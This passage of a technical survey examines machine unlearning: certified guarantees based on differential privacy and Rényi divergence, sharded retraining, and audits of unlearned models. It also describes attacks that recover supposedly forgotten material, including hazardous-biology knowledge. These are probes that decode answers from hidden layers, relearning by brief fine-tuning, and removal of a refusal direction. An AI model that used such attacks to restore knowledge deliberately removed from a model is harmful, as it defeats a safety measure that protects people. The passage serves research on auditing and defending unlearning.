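
A developer who keeps the retain set R and uses it during unlearning avoids the main obstacle to forget-only unlearning. Several procedures that use R have a proof that W' stays close to what retraining would produce, but most published methods have no proof. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) count nine papers on exact retraining, 25 on approximate methods with a proven guarantee, and 98 on approximate methods without one.

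Nearly all the guarantees limit how far the distribution of the unlearned model W' can be from that of a model made without F. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows the comparison model to come from any procedure that never sees F, such as plain retraining, or retraining followed by the same noise that the unlearning procedure adds.

### From closeness to bits

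Many guarantees use the (ε,δ) inequality from differential privacy, and the *pure* form is the case δ = 0. The *Rényi* form instead limits an average over outcomes. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α).

It approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as α falls to 1, and it never decreases as α rises.

Closeness to the comparison model limits the surviving information. Let Q be the comparison model's distribution, which may depend on R but not on F. As with plain retraining, the average divergence of W' from Q equals the surviving information plus a remainder that cannot be negative, so the surviving information is at most the average divergence. A Rényi limit of ε nats therefore also limits the surviving information to ε nats.

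The pure form gives a tighter limit than ε. The divergence is largest when there are only two outcomes, one e^ε times as likely under W' as under Q and the other e^ε times less likely. For the probabilities under Q to add up to 1, W' must produce the first outcome with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The divergence is then

ε·(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = ε·tanh(ε/2) nats.

*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* proves that this is the smallest limit on the divergence that ε alone can guarantee. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.46 nats, or 0.67 bits of information about the whole forget set. The table applies this limit to the thousand random yes/no facts.

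| ε | Most bits that can survive | Lowest average error over 1,000 facts | Lowest error on one chosen fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 49.8% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 48.5% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 42.9% | 0.002% |

The last column follows from a separate argument. Whatever F contains, the probability that W' takes any given value is at least e^(−ε) times that value's probability under Q. We can therefore treat W' as a draw from Q with probability e^(−ε), and when it is, the attacker can only guess. At ε = 10 the average over a thousand people still looks safe, but a model that meets the guarantee could reveal one chosen person's answer almost every time.

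### What δ lets through

Suppose a procedure returns a retrained model most of the time but publishes F with probability δ. It satisfies the (ε,δ) inequality even with ε = 0, and on average it reveals δ times the entropy of F given R. If F contains a billion bits that R does not reveal and δ is 0.00001, the average is 10,000 bits. For the thousand yes/no facts, it is only 0.01 bits. A δ that is small enough for a small forget set can therefore be too large for a big one.

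In practice, δ is more like a risk of total failure than a steady leak of information. If a blind guess succeeds with probability s₀, an attacker who has W' succeeds with probability at most e^ε·s₀ + δ. For a random ten-digit number with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that limit is about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from δ. The failure is unlikely for any single deletion request, but a developer who handles 100,000 requests should expect about one.

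Many procedures that satisfy the (ε,δ) inequality never publish F, and their proofs contain a much better limit than the two parameters convey. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the standard recipe for Gaussian noise. If the weights before noise are within a distance Δ of the retrained weights, the developer adds noise with standard deviation

σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

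to every weight. The divergence from a retrained model with the same noise is at most Δ²/(2σ²), which equals ε²/(4 ln(1.25/δ)). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 this is 0.021 nats, so at most 0.03 bits survive, however large F is. Someone who knew only ε and δ could not rule out 10,000 bits for the billion-bit forget set.

The same loss occurs when developers convert a Rényi guarantee to the (ε,δ) form. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) states the usual rule that a Rényi limit of ε at order α implies an (ε′,δ) guarantee with ε′ = ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1). For example, a Rényi limit of 0.1 nats at order 20 becomes (0.71, 0.00001). The Rényi limit keeps the surviving information to at most 0.14 bits, but the converted guarantee gives no limit that holds for every forget set, so a developer who has a Rényi proof should publish the Rényi figure.

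### Correcting the weights and hiding the remainder

The Gaussian recipe requires a procedure that gets close to the retrained weights, and Newton-step methods do this with one correction. Training on F and R together stops where the slopes of the two losses cancel, so at the original weights the slope on R is equal and opposite to the slope on F. Dividing the slope on F by the curvature of the loss on R estimates how far the weights must move to reach the minimum for R alone. The step lands exactly on the retrained weights when the loss is squared error, because the curvature is then constant. Other losses leave an error that the noise must mask.

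Zhang and colleagues note that these guarantees depend on the loss being convex, meaning it has a single valley. This is true of logistic regression but not of deep networks. Koloskova and colleagues list several attempts to extend certified methods to networks. All of them need a smooth loss, and one also needs the value of the smallest curvature at a unique best model. The total noise also grows with the size of the network. If the remaining distance is 0.001, the recipe with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 adds noise of about 0.005 to each weight. Over a million weights, this moves the model by about 4.8, nearly 5,000 times the distance the noise is meant to hide.

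Without noise, a correction that brings the model very close to the retrained one doesn't by itself limit the surviving information, because the last few digits of the weights could still encode F. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) corrects a least-squares model using F and only a small sample of R, and proves that no method with the same access can achieve a better rate of error. The correction is meant to remove the bias that bad data introduced, and the result doesn't have to be independent of F.

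Rounding causes a different problem, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic but the released model is stored as rounded numbers. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a service that updates stored totals after each deletion and uses them to solve for the new model. Rounding errors build up in the totals, so even if the service solves its stored equations perfectly, the model it releases can be too far from the one retraining would produce.

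Their check uses an approximate inverse of the matrix in the exact equations to bound the distance between the released weights and the exact solution on R. Suppose the error in that inverse is at most 0.01, and multiplying the inverse by the residual (the amount by which the released weights fail to satisfy the equations) gives at most 0.001. The distance is then at most 0.001/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.00101, and a developer can use this figure as Δ when choosing noise. They demonstrated the check on a ridge-regression layer on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter model. Convex methods can be used with a large network in this way, but the certificate covers only the top layer. If the frozen model was trained on F, the information in it remains.

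### Fine-tuning with noise

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by adding noise at every step of fine-tuning:

1. Shrink the original weights, if necessary, so that their length is at most C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on R and shrink it, if necessary, to length at most C₁.
3. Take a step of size γ along the shortened gradient, then add Gaussian noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps, T.

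To prove the guarantee, they compare this run with one that starts from a retrained model. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and because of the shortened gradients, each step can push the runs apart by only a limited amount. The noise gradually hides the difference. Without weight decay, a variance per step of

σ² = 9·log(1/δ)·(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(ε²T)

is enough. More steps reduce the noise in each one until T reaches C₀/(γC₁). At that point the variances add up to about four times what the standard one-time addition of noise would need. (Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter but more complicated formula in practice.) The advantage of spreading the noise out is that fine-tuning can repair some of the damage between additions.

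Fine-tuning often can't restore enough of the lost accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why a guarantee this general requires a lot of computation. It holds for any two starting models, so it must hold when one of them has random weights. Suppose the procedure produces a poor model 1% of the time when it starts from W. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, it can produce a poor model at most about 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. The procedure would therefore almost always train a good model from scratch, so if it were much faster than retraining, it would be a faster way to retrain. The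 argument assumes that slightly lowering the required performance doesn't make retraining much faster.

Their remedy is to set the noise according to an estimate of the real distance between W and the retrained model, which is usually much less than 2C₀. They add the noise to one block of weights at a time while freezing the rest. The Rényi divergence bounds for the blocks add up, so ten blocks at 0.05 nats each give a total of 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. The method greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the only datasets they tried. But the certificate now depends on the estimated distance, and if the real distance exceeds the estimate with probability ρ, then ρ weakens the guarantee in the same way as δ. Measuring the distance directly would require retraining, which the developer wanted to avoid.

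Langevin methods also use noisy gradient descent, but their proofs rely on the shape of the loss. *Langevin Unlearning (2024)* shows that the Rényi divergence between the run from W and the run from a retrained model shrinks as both continue on R. The simplest case is a loss whose curvature is always at least m. Each sufficiently small step of size η then reduces the distance between two models to at most 1 − ηm times its previous value. If ηm is 0.1, fifty steps reduce the distance to about half a per cent of what it was, before counting the effect of the noise. The proof extends to losses with many local minima under further conditions. According to Koloskova and colleagues, most methods of this type require the developer to know how quickly the slope of the loss can change, which is practical only for simpler models.

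### Retraining in pieces

Sharded retraining, as in SISA, leaves no surviving information and requires no noise or assumptions about the loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion, but the developer has to train and maintain more models.

The compute needed for deletion also depends on how F is distributed across the shards. Suppose a developer scatters the 200 question-answer pairs about the ten forgotten authors at random over 100 shards. The pairs will fall in about 87 of them, so deletion takes nearly as much compute as full retraining. If the developer keeps each author's pairs in a single shard, at most ten shards need retraining.

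Newer versions need less computation because they retrain only small modules attached to a shared network. The guarantee then applies only to the modules, and the shared network must never have been trained on F.

### Private from the start

If the original training already satisfied differential privacy, the model is close to a retrained one before anyone asks for deletion, so the developer can leave it unchanged. The largest complete model discussed here uses this approach. In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team (2025) describe training a language model with 1 billion parameters using differential privacy throughout. They warn against making only the fine-tuning private, which takes less compute, because the base model may already have memorized personal information.

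Private training reduces accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) asked models to write about subjects from Wikipedia and measured the percentage of their stated facts that were correct. VaultGemma (ε = 2) averaged 22.0%. A non-private Gemma 3 model of the same nominal size averaged 26.6%, and a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture averaged 28.7%.

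The guarantee also weakens quickly as F grows, because differential privacy normally protects one record at a time. For k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new δ exceeds 1 at 13 records, so the inequality no longer rules anything out for sets of that size or larger, including the 200 pairs about the ten authors.

De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, shows that a per-record guarantee can still leave a whole dataset identifiable. De constructs a large collection of possible datasets and a list of numerical questions about them. Changing one record barely affects any answer, so Gaussian noise can hide the change, but the full lists of answers for any two of the datasets are far apart. Someone who sees all the noisy answers can therefore identify the dataset, even though δ is exponentially small in the number of records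 n. In the pure form, where δ = 0, the answers could reveal at most 3εn bits.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

How accurate could the best possible unlearning procedure be? Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, nearly settle this for models with d weights and a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. They measure *excess risk*, the amount by which a model's average loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible. After up to m deletions from n records, the best achievable excess risk is of the order

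1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from a finite sample. The second is a penalty for deletion, which arises because an adversary may choose the deleted records. For example, removing the m highest values from a sample of n can shift its mean by about m/n, even if the company retrains perfectly.

The table compares the penalties for a million records, 1,000 weights and ε = 1. The figures leave out constant factors, so only large differences matter. For comparison, the ordinary sampling error is 10⁻⁶.

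| Method | Penalty | 100 deletions | 10,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 10⁻² | 100 |
| Newton step with noise | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| Retraining | (m/n)² | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Best possible | (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

At ε = 1, the best possible procedure reduces the retraining penalty by only 0.2%. Halving the penalty requires an ε of about 347, which allows about 501 bits to survive, or half a bit per weight. When ε is far larger than the number of weights, the optimal procedure usually returns a model very close to the one trained on F and R together, which is more accurate because it keeps most of F's influence.

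For any guarantee strict enough to matter, approximate unlearning in this setting can save time but cannot noticeably improve accuracy over retraining. The Newton step matches the accuracy of retraining for small deletion requests but is much less accurate for large ones.

Regehr and colleagues also prove that allowing a positive δ brings no meaningful gain in accuracy. In differential privacy, a positive δ often does improve accuracy, which is why developers accept it. For unlearning with these losses, a developer could require the pure form (δ = 0), and so get a real limit in bits, with almost no loss of accuracy. Nobody has proved the same for deep networks.

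### Setting the noise by simulation

All the noise-based methods so far need a worst-case bound on how much F can affect the weights. PAC Privacy, the framework of Xiao and Devadas, instead estimates the effect by running the procedure many times on simulated data. Applied to unlearning, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the forget sets that might have existed alongside R.
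2. Draw a forget set, train on it together with R, run the unlearning procedure and record the resulting weights.
3. Repeat this many times and measure how much the weights vary.
4. Add enough Gaussian noise to keep the mutual information below a chosen budget.

For one weight with variance v across the runs and noise of variance σ², the surviving information is at most ½·log(1 + v/σ²), because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. If v is 0.04 and the budget is 0.1 nats, σ² has to be about 0.18.

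This approach needs no assumptions about the loss, because the procedure can be a black box. It can also need much less noise than a worst-case method. If different forget sets move the weights in only a few directions, the developer can put most of the noise in those directions, and the total noise need not grow with the size of the model.

The formula overestimates the leak when the weights do not follow a bell curve. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) compares several ways of choosing noise for the same budget. One of them, SR-PAC, bases the choice on how much uncertainty about the data remains after the noisy release, instead of on the variance.

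On a large language model, this procedure would take hundreds of training runs, one for each simulated forget set, when the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining the model even once. Those runs would also miss most of the ways the weights can vary. In a model with seven billion weights, a hundred runs can show variation in at most 99 directions, and information about F could survive in any of the others.

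The method is more practical for a small module fine-tuned on top of a frozen model that was never trained on F. With the invented authors, a developer could generate new sets of ten biographies from the same kinds of attributes, fine-tune a module on each set together with the other 190 authors, and then unlearn that set. A hundred such runs are feasible. Real people's records aren't produced by a known generator, so the developer would have to choose a distribution for them, and the limit in bits would depend on that choice.

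## What do audits of outputs and hidden layers find?

Most published unlearning methods come with no proof that the model has forgotten the data, so researchers must test the finished model. The simplest audits examine only outputs, either by measuring accuracy on the forget set F or by running a membership attack, which guesses from the outputs whether a record was in the training data. Other audits train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from the audited model's activations. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the fact. If it predicts badly, either the information is missing or the probe is too simple to read it.

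### Passing output tests by changing one layer

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately superficial unlearning method to see whether output tests would detect it. They started with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and chose one of its ten classes to forget. They froze every layer except the last, then trained that layer to copy the original model's scores with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds, while the five unlearning methods they compared it with took roughly 30 to 60 times as long.

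The altered model stopped recognising the forgotten class, and its test accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a retrained model. It came closer to the retrained model on a membership attack than any of the five methods did, and it came second on a comparison of output probabilities. But every layer below the last was identical to the original model's.

To see what those layers still contained, the researchers replaced each model's last layer with one that had random weights. They trained only this new layer, on a random 2% of the full training data, and tested it on new images of the forgotten class. Accuracy was at most 41% with the retrained model and over 82% with models from three published unlearning methods.

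The test needs the retrained model for comparison because the 2% sample included labelled images of the forgotten class. The new layer could learn something about the class from those images, using general features such as edges and shapes. Without the retrained model's 41%, an auditor might attribute the whole 82% to failed unlearning.

### An index for hidden layers

Jeon and colleagues turned the idea into a score, the *Information Difference Index*. Let Y be a label that records whether an image belongs to F, and let Z be the activations of one layer. They estimate I(Z;Y) for the unlearned model, the original model and the retrained model, and calculate

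index = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained),

where the sums run over the last few blocks of layers. An index of 0 means that the layers reveal as much about the label as a retrained model's do, and 1 means as much as the original's.

The estimates come from a method called InfoNCE. A second network, the critic, gives a score s(z,y) to any pairing of activations z with a label y. For a batch of images, the estimate is the average of

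log [ e^s(z,y) / mean of e^s(z,y′) over all labels y′ in the batch ].

The estimate of mutual information is high when the critic scores activations higher with their own label than with the labels of other images. On average, the estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information, so training the critic to raise it gives a lower limit. Jeon and colleagues give the critic the same design as the network's remaining layers but start it from new random weights.

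The model with only its last layer changed scored exactly 1.000 because its other layers matched the original's. SALUN, which mainly changes the weights most important for F, scored 0.936, and fine-tuning on the retain set R scored 0.671. SCRUB, which trains a copy to imitate the original on R and differ from it on F, scored −0.056. Scores differed on a larger image collection with five forgotten classes, where fine-tuning scored 0.102 and SCRUB 0.517.

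The formula requires a retrained model, which developers who use approximate unlearning usually don't have. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference, but an index of 0 then means only that the two models are equally readable.

### Splitting the information between two models

An audit can also examine which information the original and unlearned models share. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) first trained linear probes on every layer of language models that had supposedly forgotten some of the invented authors. The probes could tell whether a text belonged to F for all the main unlearning methods tested.

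The researchers then split the information about this label into four parts. Some of it is available from either model (redundant), some only from the original model, some only from the unlearned model, and some only from both together. They call the redundant part *residual knowledge*, and they call the part available only from the original model *unlearned knowledge*.

The redundant part is estimated by training two logistic-regression probes, one on the final hidden layer of each model. Both probes predict the label, and training penalizes disagreement between them. The estimate is the entropy of the label minus the average log loss of the two probes. The unlearned knowledge is the total information in the original model minus this estimate, because the two parts should add up to that total.

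These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All values are in bits except forget quality, which measures how closely the outputs match a retrained model's. The last column is the sum of the two parts.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on F | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Ascent on F, ordinary training on R | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
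| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

NPO and SimNPO train the model with the answers in F as negative examples, and RMU pushes the model's activations on F away from their usual values.

The sums should all be equal, because every method started from the same original model. They range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so either the estimates are off by as much as a quarter of a bit or the researchers did not calculate them as described.

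The low figure for retraining is also hard to explain. In the paper's examples, the probes separate questions about forgotten authors from questions about retained ones. A probe could do this by recognising the authors' names, which should also be possible in a retrained model, since it processes the same names. The original model learned about both groups in the same way, so nothing obvious in its training would make it represent them differently.

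Residual knowledge also excludes any information that unlearning adds, such as refusals that distinguish the forgotten authors, because only the unlearned model contains it. Nor does it include information available only from both models together, which is the kind that exposed Alice's salary.

Goel and colleagues use Fano's inequality to relate bits to the probes' error rate, but they print a version that is useless for a yes/no label:

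error ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − log 2) / log 2.

Since H(Y) is at most log 2, the right side is never above zero. The binary form, h(error) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y;Z), gives a useful bound. If both labels are equally common, 0.41 bits implies an error of at least 14.2%, and 0.08 bits implies at least 33.5%. But these estimates come from logistic probes, which give only a lower limit on the total information in the layer, so a better probe could make fewer errors than these minimums. A probe that errs 14.2% of the time does prove that the layer contains at least 0.41 bits.

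The strongest support for the audit is that models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack. Goel and colleagues tried to undo the unlearning by fine-tuning on a few harmless examples and, separately, by removing the direction in the activations associated with refusal. The reported coefficients relating residual knowledge to attack success were 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the refusal direction, higher in every case than those for a standard membership score. The paper calls them both regression coefficients and correlations. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success.

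They also propose using the two probes as a filter that declines to answer when both classify a question as concerning F with high confidence. The filter raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. However, one of the probes reads the original model, so the developer would have to keep and run a model that has not forgotten F.

### New decoders for old activations

A yes/no label cannot show whether a model still holds the answers themselves. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to write out those answers. The paper also presents a theorem about how an answer can be present in the activations but absent from the output.

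In a language model, the last layer turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the word probabilities unchanged. Suppose that the forgotten fact U shifts the hidden state Z along some direction by an amount μ, on top of Gaussian noise with variance τ². Let ε be the most that a unit step in this direction can change any word's score, after subtracting the change common to all words. With C for the prompt and the words so far, and O for the next word, the theorem states that

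I(U;Z) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²) and I(U;O|C) ≤ ε²·Var(μ),

where N is the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy as μ. If μ is Gaussian with three times the variance of the noise, the hidden state contains at least 1 bit about the fact. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing.

The assumptions cannot hold for the model described. The proof requires the noise to be independent of the context and the fact, but the network calculates Z from C without any randomness, so the context and the fact together determine the noise. For the same reason, I(U;O|C) is zero for every model, including an original model that answers perfectly. Given the context, the next word depends only on a random draw unrelated to the fact. The lower limit also vanishes when the fact has a fixed list of possible values, such as countries, because N is then zero.

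The conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem. If one coordinate of the hidden state records whether an author was born north or south of the equator, and the last layer ignores that coordinate, the hidden state contains 1 bit about the author's birthplace and the output contains none. Jeon and colleagues produced this situation in practice by changing only the last layer.

To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new last layer, or probe, for each hidden layer. Each probe started as a copy of the unlearned model's last layer. They trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers and tested it on the other 20%. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe on layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. They found similar leaks across datasets of invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology.

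How well RMU appeared to forget depended on the probe. It had the lowest residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' audit, which used logistic probes, and it had also done well against linear probes on multiple-choice biology questions. But on the biology questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues' writing probes recovered more from RMU than from NPO or SimNPO.

They compared the unlearned models with the original, but they did not report probing a retrained or never-trained model. This matters because their probes are large. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the probe is a new last layer with about 131 million weights. The probe also learns from other questions in F, so if several questions concern the same author or news story, the training questions may reveal some of the test answers. Probing a model that had never seen F would show how much of the score comes from the probe's own training.

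The same problem affects their relearning test, in which they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles. The scores below measure how well a model continues the articles word for word and answers questions about them. PARS, the researchers' own method, trains a model to defeat the probes.

| Method | Continuation, before | After | Questions, before | After |
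|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Ascent on F, ordinary training on R | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After the attack, two of the models continued the articles better than the original model did. Traces of earlier training can't explain all of that ability, so at least some of it came from the articles used in the attack. We can't tell how much because the table doesn't include a retrained model for comparison.

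PARS resisted the attack best, but by less than the paper claims. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that it cut the two scores by 61% and 19% compared with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, but their table shows cuts of 35% and 10%. On the invented authors, PARS did no better than NPO after relearning, and both scored 20.4.

PARS had a membership score of −104.6 for the invented authors, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. The paper treats lower scores as better, but such an extreme score means that the model assigns the forgotten text an abnormally low probability, which would help an attacker identify what it was meant to forget.

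### Testing close to the forgotten examples

Unlearning may also work on the exact examples in F but fail on slightly altered ones. *The Unseen Threat* tests this by adding small random changes to forgotten images and comparing how often two models still name the right class:

ratio = Pr[unlearned model is right] / Pr[retrained model is right].

The paper calls this ratio residual knowledge, a term that Goel and colleagues use for an unrelated quantity. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises the altered images more often than the retrained model does.

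In the main experiment, the researchers made classifiers forget half of CIFAR-10's training images of airplanes, and tested each forgotten image with 100 noisy copies. The original model's ratio was always above 1. Fine-tuning on R alone left the ratio nearly as high, while gradient ascent on F pushed it below 1 even without noise. The paper reports that over 7% of forgotten images still had a ratio above 1 when the noise was too faint to notice.

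Some of that 7% may be due to chance, because even two retrained models will disagree on some noisy images. The paper gives retraining a ratio of exactly 1 because it compares the retrained model with itself. Comparing it with a second retrained model would have shown how far the ratio differs from 1 when unlearning is perfect.

In a smaller experiment, the reference model had itself been trained on F, the images to be forgotten. The researchers pre-trained one network on all of CIFAR-10, including F, then fine-tuned it with F to get the original model and without F to get the "retrained" reference model.

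The paper also argues that a proven (ε,δ) guarantee does not protect against this kind of test, and that disagreement near forgotten examples is inevitable. But a guarantee on the weights covers everything computed from them, including outputs on noisy images. It does not ensure that a particular unlearned model will agree with a particular retrained model on every image, but two retrained models don't agree on every image either.

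The proof that disagreement is inevitable also has a gap. It starts from a lemma that certain unusual models occur with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), but then treats this upper bound as a lower bound. It also assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Even if the result held, it would guarantee disagreement with a probability of only about three in 100,000 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

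*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The method replaces some of a text's words with close neighbours, measures how the model's loss changes across the variants, and trains a classifier on the pattern. The loss varied much less around forgotten texts than around retained texts or texts the model had never seen. If unlearning had made the forgotten texts look unseen, the classifier could not have told the two apart. The difference shows that unlearning left a trace, but not whether the model still knows what the texts contained.

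### One bit, whatever the text contains

The index of Jeon and colleagues and the residual knowledge of Goel and colleagues both concern whether an example is in F. That yes/no label carries at most 1 bit, or 0.47 bits if F is a tenth of the data. A residual of 0.08 bits is therefore information about the label, not 0.08 bits of a surviving biography. A model could recite F in full and still have no residual knowledge by this measure, if it remembered forgotten and retained authors equally well and represented the two groups so similarly that no probe could separate them.

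The writing probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues come closer to measuring content, but they score overlap with the right answer instead of bits.

### Why a random network scores below zero

Calling any of these scores mutual information raises a deeper problem. If a layer never gives two different images the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the image from its activations, and with it every label that the image determines. I(Z;Y) would then equal H(Y) for the original, unlearned and retrained models, whatever their weights, and the index's numerator and denominator would both be zero.

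Although real layers are not perfectly invertible, a layer that outputs thousands of numbers will rarely produce identical outputs for two different photographs, even if its weights are random. The true mutual information should therefore hardly depend on training. Yet when Jeon and colleagues tested a randomly initialised network, it scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100.

They take these scores as evidence that the index correctly detects a lack of information. But the surviving information I(W';F|R) is zero for both a random network and a retrained one, while the index is −1.281 for the first and 0 for the second. The scores differ because training on R makes images easier to sort into classes, including a class the network has never seen. The index measures how much a critic of limited size can extract from the activations.

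### Usable information

This quantity has a theory of its own. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from the example of an encrypted military message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to someone who cannot break the code. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

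I_𝒱(Z→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|Z).

H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing Z, and H_𝒱(Y|Z) is the lowest when predictors can see Z. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are independent fair coin flips, and the forgotten fact is whether they match. A linear probe can do no better than guessing, so it has zero usable information, while a small network that can multiply the coordinates has a full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold a lot of information in a form too nonlinear for a given probe to use. This could explain why the two audits of RMU reached conflicting verdicts, although they also used different models and data.

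*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version of this measure for single cases. If the best probe gives an author's true country a probability of 0.5% without the activations and 40% with them, the activations provide log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, of usable information about that author. The figure is negative if the activations lower that probability. An auditor could use it to find the few people whose records survived even when the average looks safe.

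Comparing the model with a retrained one becomes meaningful again when we measure usable information. The true mutual information may be almost the same in both models, but a fixed family of probes can extract much more from one than from the other. The gap between 82% and 41% in the test with new last layers is a difference in usable information.

But usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message makes more of its information usable without adding any, and *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that converting text into a neural network's features often has the same effect. The lower bound on an attacker's error depends on that inequality, so a limit on usable information applies only to attackers who stay within the chosen family. Someone who has downloaded the model can use a larger probe than the auditor did, or change the weights until the model's own last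 layer can decode the answers again.

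## What do relearning attacks show about the information left in the weights?

A relearning attack trains an unlearned model a little further and checks whether the forgotten material comes back. Because the attack changes the weights, it can expose information that a probe on fixed weights misses. But the training also adds information. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on a forgotten biography and the model then recites it, the whole recital may come from the fine-tuning. In the rate-distortion bound, T is the material about the forget set F that the attacker supplies. When T is all of F, the weights can't provide any further information about F, so I(W';F|R,T) is zero no matter how much of F they contain.

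Recovery alone therefore proves nothing, which is why Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning test was hard to interpret.

One remedy is to run the same attack on a retrained model, as Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on forgotten answers about invented authors, and the table gives their scores for how much it could reproduce. They also developed the pruning method in the last row.

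| Model | Before the attack | After training on R | After training on F and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Pruning | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

Training on the retain set R nearly quadrupled RMU's score but did not change the retrained model's score. R contained none of the forgotten answers, so they must have come from RMU's weights. Even when the attack data included the forget set F, the retrained model reached only 0.071, so the attack was too brief to teach the answers from scratch. RMU's rise to 0.742 therefore also depended on information left in its weights.

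### Training on some facts and testing on others

For facts that a model learned in its original training, a retrained model is usually too expensive to make. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to test for surviving information without one. They start from a strict definition of removal, which requires zero mutual information between the answer to a question and the weights after unlearning. This means that if the answer had been different, the weights should not be predictably different. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

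Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, and split them at random into five groups of 157.
2. Unlearn all five groups, using plain sentences that state the facts.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups, now written as multiple-choice questions.
4. Test it on the fifth group.

Training on the four groups cannot teach the model the answers in the fifth. It can only undo a general tendency to withhold answers, so any accuracy above chance on the fifth group must come from information that was already in the weights.

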